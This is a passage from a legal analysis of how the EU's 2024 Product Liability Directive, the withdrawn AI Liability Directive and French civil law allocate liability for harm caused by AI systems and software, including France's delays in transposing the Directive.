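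The 2024 Directive keeps the defence but makes it harder to use for software. The manufacturer must show that nobody could have discovered the defect while the product was under its control, and that control may last for years after the sale. A company that releases a system able to learn dangerous behaviour will also find it hard to argue that nobody could have discovered this ability. The defence could still succeed if the harm comes from a specific flaw that no known test could have revealed. The Commission had proposed abolishing member states' right to opt out of the defence, but the final text restores it in a narrower form.

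If he had to choose, Borghetti would remove the long-stop period for bodily injury rather than this defence. The Commission had proposed 15 years for injuries that appear late, which he called hardly satisfactory. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights held, in a Swiss case, that a ten-year limit violated the right to a fair trial because it expired before the victim could have known that he was ill. The adopted limit of 25 years is a real improvement, but Borghetti's point still applies to the smaller number of people it excludes, such as those whose illness appears 30 years after they used a medicine.

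Assessments of the final Directive are mixed. Wagner considers it a complete overhaul of the 1985 law, but regrets that there was no time to reconsider the foundations. Like Borghetti, he sees no good reason to exclude commercial property. In *New product liability in the Age of AI*, De Boiscuille (2026) describes the reform as a "conservative modernisation" that brings AI within product liability but is limited in how far it can ensure compensation. Wagner expects national law to keep filling the gaps. Borghetti had already observed that victims in many member states rely on national rules alongside the EU regime or instead of it, partly because those rules sometimes give producers fewer defences.

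## The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and what French law offers

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault claims under national law easier to prove for people whom product liability does not help, such as a job applicant screened out by a biased recruitment system. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement on it. The formal withdrawal came on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026).

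### What the proposal would have changed

The proposal would not have changed the basis of liability. National law would still have defined fault and the kinds of harm eligible for compensation, so the new rules could have helped victims of discrimination in countries whose courts compensate that harm. The rules would have applied only to non-contractual claims, and member states could have kept rules more favourable to victims.

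Suppose a company ranks applicants with an AI system and turns down a qualified woman because of her low score. She suspects that the developer trained the system on records of past hires, nearly all of them men. Recruitment systems are generally high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, so she could have used the proposal's disclosure rules. If she had asked the developer for the evidence and it had refused, a court could have ordered disclosure on much the same conditions as under the 2024 Directive. If she had already sued the developer and it disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty in question.

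Even with the records, she might be able to show that the data was poor but not that poor data produced her low score. The proposal's second tool was a rebuttable presumption of that link, on three conditions:

1. The developer was at fault because it breached a duty directly intended to prevent this kind of harm. For a high-risk system, this had to be one of certain duties in the AI Act, such as those on data quality.
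2. It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the score.
3. The score had caused her harm.

She would still have had to prove the first and third conditions, unless the developer's refusal to disclose evidence satisfied the first. The third could be difficult to prove. If forty people applied for one post, a fair score might not have got her the job, and only some member states compensate people for a lost chance. The developer could also have rebutted the presumption, for example by showing that the system gave her the same score after retraining on better data.

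The presumption would not have applied if the claimant could reasonably have obtained the evidence and expertise to prove the link. For AI that was not high-risk, it would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

The proposal would therefore have helped claimants prove only the causal link between the breach and the system's output. A careful developer whose system still harmed someone would have owed nothing. The Commission deferred the question of strict liability for operators to a review five years later.

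### Borghetti and the ELI response

Borghetti's twelve-page article *Responsabilité civile et intelligence artificielle* (2025) discusses civil liability and AI more broadly, from a French perspective. His other text from that year, a chapter on the 2024 Directive and French law, does not mention the proposed AI Liability Directive.

The closest joint text is the ELI's 2022 consultation response, which predates the Commission's proposal. Koch and colleagues thought that fault liability might be illusory for some AI applications, since victims often cannot prove which duty somebody breached. They suggested presuming a breach unless the defendant proves that it did everything one could reasonably expect given current knowledge. They compared this with liability for animals, where in many countries the keeper must prove that he took proper care. A dog, for example, may bite because of how its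 keeper trained it over several years.

This would have helped victims more than the Commission's presumption, because it covers the fault itself. But the ELI jurists wanted courts to presume a breach only where proving it would be disproportionately difficult or costly. They also wanted separate rules for biased recruitment software, so the rejected applicant might not have benefited either.

They would have considered strict liability only for AI that is inherently dangerous, and doubted that the AI Act's high-risk category identifies such systems. For example, a recruitment system can be classed as high-risk without putting anyone in physical danger.

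They also thought that a company that replaces an employee with AI should be as liable for the AI as it would have been for the employee. Courts would judge the AI by human standards until it became better than people at preventing harm, and then compare it with similar systems on the market. Carnat had relied on Borghetti's 2019 chapter to reject the human comparison for self-driving cars, so the joint text may be a compromise on this point.

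The response makes only a tentative suggestion about product safety law. If a product becomes dangerous after it goes on sale, EU law requires the producer to monitor the risk and, if necessary, recall the product. National law decides whether victims can claim compensation if the producer fails to do so. The ELI jurists asked the EU to consider harmonising liability for such failures, alongside strict liability for defects.

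### Fault in French law

French law already allows claims over such breaches. In his 2025 chapter *Die neue Produkthaftungsrichtlinie und das französische Recht*, Borghetti explains that French law in principle treats any breach of a statutory duty as a fault under Article 1240 of the Civil Code, the general rule on fault liability. He finds this automatic link extremely problematic and notes that most other countries attach restrictive conditions.

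The link would help the rejected applicant. If the developer's training data fell short of the AI Act's requirements, the breach would itself be the fault. If she has a legitimate reason, she can also ask a judge to order measures to secure evidence before any trial, under Article 145 of the Code of Civil Procedure.

French judges can also infer causation from the circumstances. In litigation over whether the hepatitis B vaccine had caused neurological disease, the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, encouraged lower courts to do this despite the scientific uncertainty. Borghetti criticizes these decisions. The EU's Court of Justice largely accepted the approach in 2017, but barred French courts from turning it into a fixed presumption that would reverse the burden of proof in product liability cases.

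France therefore has rough equivalents of both tools in the withdrawn proposal, although the French versions leave more to the individual judge. Its withdrawal probably matters less in France than in countries with stricter rules of proof.

In France, a victim who has a contract with the person who harmed her must normally sue under that contract, so the general fault rule mainly helps people without one, such as job applicants and bystanders. Product liability applies whether or not there is a contract.

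### Custody of a robot or a program

Article 1242 makes people strictly liable for harm caused by things in their custody. If a household robot knocks a guest down the stairs, she does not have to prove that the robot was defective or that its owner was careless. Because the robot was moving and hit her, courts presume that it caused the harm. They also presume that the owner had custody of it, meaning the power to use, direct and control it. Proving that he took good care of the robot is not a defence. To escape liability, he would have to show an unforeseeable and unavoidable outside cause, though the guest's own fault could reduce what he owes.

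The owner may object that he had no control, because the manufacturer wrote the software and updates it remotely. French courts faced a similar problem in the 1950s, after bottles of liquid oxygen exploded. The Cour de cassation refused to hold the carrier liable without asking whether he could control what happened inside the bottles. Lawyers have since distinguished custody of a thing's behaviour from custody of its structure. By analogy, the owner would answer for where and when he lets the robot run, and the manufacturer for how its software makes decisions. But a learning robot's behaviour depends on both its use and its software, so the distinction could leave the guest arguing about whether to sue the owner or the manufacturer.

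Standalone software is a harder case. The Civil Code refers to "things" without qualification, which could include a program. The government's 2017 draft reform of civil liability would have limited the rule to tangible things. This could mean that the current rule is wider, or that the drafters thought it already covered only tangible things and wanted to confirm that.

Even if a court accepted the recruitment system as a thing, the applicant would have to show that it played an active part in the harm, without a physical impact to point to. It would also be unclear who had custody, because the employer uses the system and decides what to do with the scores, while the developer may run it on its own servers and can change it at any time. Liability based on custody is therefore much more useful to people hurt by a machine than to people harmed by a program's answer.

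Custodian liability works best against users. In a case about a French hospital whose defective heated mattress had burned a patient, the Court of Justice held in 2011 that the 1985 Directive did not prevent strict liability for those who use a product in their work. A hospital that uses a surgical robot is in a similar position. A victim who sues the manufacturer as custodian may in effect be arguing that the product was unsafe, and product liability law is then an obstacle.

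### How product liability limits French claims

France did not particularly need the 1985 Directive. Since the 1930s its courts had treated selling a defective product as a fault in itself, even if the seller could not have discovered the defect. Buyers also had a warranty against hidden defects, which they could enforce against earlier sellers, including the manufacturer. Borghetti writes that the Directive was meant to improve victims' position but reduced their rights in France.

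The French Parliament took until 1998 to transpose the 1985 Product Liability Directive, almost ten years after the deadline. The main obstacle was the development risk defence. Blood transfusions had infected many people with HIV, some of them before anyone could detect the virus, and the defence would have left those victims without compensation. The compromise kept the defence but excluded products of the human body from it. The rules are now in Articles 1245 to 1245-17 of the Civil Code.

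Under EU law, victims can still bring other national claims against a producer, but only on a different basis from a safety defect. This matters in France because the general time limits are much longer:

| | Product liability, 1985 rules | Product liability, 2024 rules | French general law | French general law, bodily injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to sue | 3 years | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years after the injury stabilises |
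| Long-stop period | 10 years | 10 years, or 25 for injuries slow to appear | 20 years | None |

If the robot went on sale in 2027 and knocked the guest down in 2038, a product liability claim would normally be too late. The 25-year limit would not apply, because her injury was obvious at once. A fault claim against the manufacturer would still be in time.

Borghetti sees two ways to decide whether such a claim rests on a different basis. A court can compare the legal labels, and by that test fault and custody always differ from defect. Or it can look at what the claimant accuses the producer of, and reject the claim if this is a safety defect under another name. He prefers the second. Under the first, the old French idea that selling a defective product is a fault would create a rival system of strict liability without the Directive's time limits.

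The Cour de cassation has required a fault distinct from the defect since 2010. In November 2023 it gave two examples of such a fault: keeping a product on the market despite knowing of its defect, and breaching the duty of care over the product's risks. Borghetti thinks the second example covers a manufacturer that negligently fails to discover a defect after sale, but he is unsure whether every breach of the rules on monitoring medicines would count.

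The same doubt will arise over AI, since the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them in use. The guest would have a good argument if the manufacturer had received data showing that the robot misjudged stairs but never looked at the data. Her argument would be weaker if the manufacturer had merely filed a monitoring report late.

### What the 2024 Directive changes in France

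Borghetti praises the technical quality of the new Directive's treatment of intangible products. The most important gap he finds concerns updates. The text implies that manufacturers must provide the updates needed for safety, but does not make clear how long this duty lasts or how far a contract can limit it.

He also doubts that France needed a reform aimed at new technology. Its courts have heard many cases about medicines and some about electricity, but he knows of none about high-tech products outside healthcare. He expects the new rules to apply mainly to ordinary products for the time being.

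The chapter adds an argument to his case for letting victims sue shops. The 2024 Directive makes fulfilment service providers liable, although they have even less control over the products than shops do and are often harder for victims to identify.

Borghetti expects three difficulties when France transposes the 2024 Product Liability Directive. The first is damage to professional property. If a defective robot wrecks a hotel's reception desk, French product liability covers the desk, even though the 1985 Directive does not. The Court of Justice allowed this in 2009 because such damage lay outside the 1985 Directive and states were free to regulate it. The 2024 Directive can be read as fully harmonising the rules on such damage. On that reading, France would have to remove this protection from its product liability rules, and the hotelier would need another basis for his claim. This would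 be a step backwards by Borghetti's standard, since he wants the EU to cover professional property.

The second is the development risk defence. France can keep its present exception for products of the human body or, if it gives convincing reasons, add others. Borghetti expects France to exclude the defence for health products, as the 2017 draft reform would have done. He does not think this is a bad idea, but warns that it could revive the argument that delayed the first transposition.

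His third concern is the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove. He regards it as a rule about the standard of proof, through which the EU intervenes in national court procedure. He says French judges already relax that standard in practice, so copying the rule into French law might change nothing, or might encourage judges to go further and upset the balance between the parties. If France leaves it out, the Commission could bring infringement proceedings. He is more reserved here than in 2023, when he thought the proposal's rules on proof went in the right direction.

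### Transposition so far

France has again been slow to transpose a European directive. In December 2025 the member of parliament Sacha Houlié asked the justice minister, in *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*, when a bill would come and whether it would be part of the wider reform of civil liability, unfinished since 2017. On 27 January 2026 the ministry sent a draft to the Paris Bar for comment.

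Kowalski (2026), in *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français*, reviewed that draft for the Bar and found that it did not expressly mention medically recognised psychological harm, the loss of private data, or the liability of companies whose software becomes a component of another product. All three matter for AI. The draft also left the French criteria for defect unchanged, which Kowalski accepted because the list is open-ended and French courts do not interpret it narrowly.

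France looks likely to miss the 9 December 2026 deadline. On 25 November, the government presented a bill adapting French law to various EU rules, according to the Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026*. On 3 December, actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l'avenir incertain* reported that Parliament had still not adopted the previous such bill. Its summary of the new bill's 52 articles mentions the AI Act and the screening of foreign investment, among other subjects, but not product liability.

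Until France transposes the Directive, victims cannot rely on its text directly against a private company. French courts must interpret the existing articles in line with it as far as the wording allows. They should be able to treat software as a product, because the Civil Code defines a product as any movable property and does not require it to be tangible. But a court could hardly add warehousing companies to a list of defendants that does not include them. A victim who loses compensation because of the delay may have a claim against the French state.
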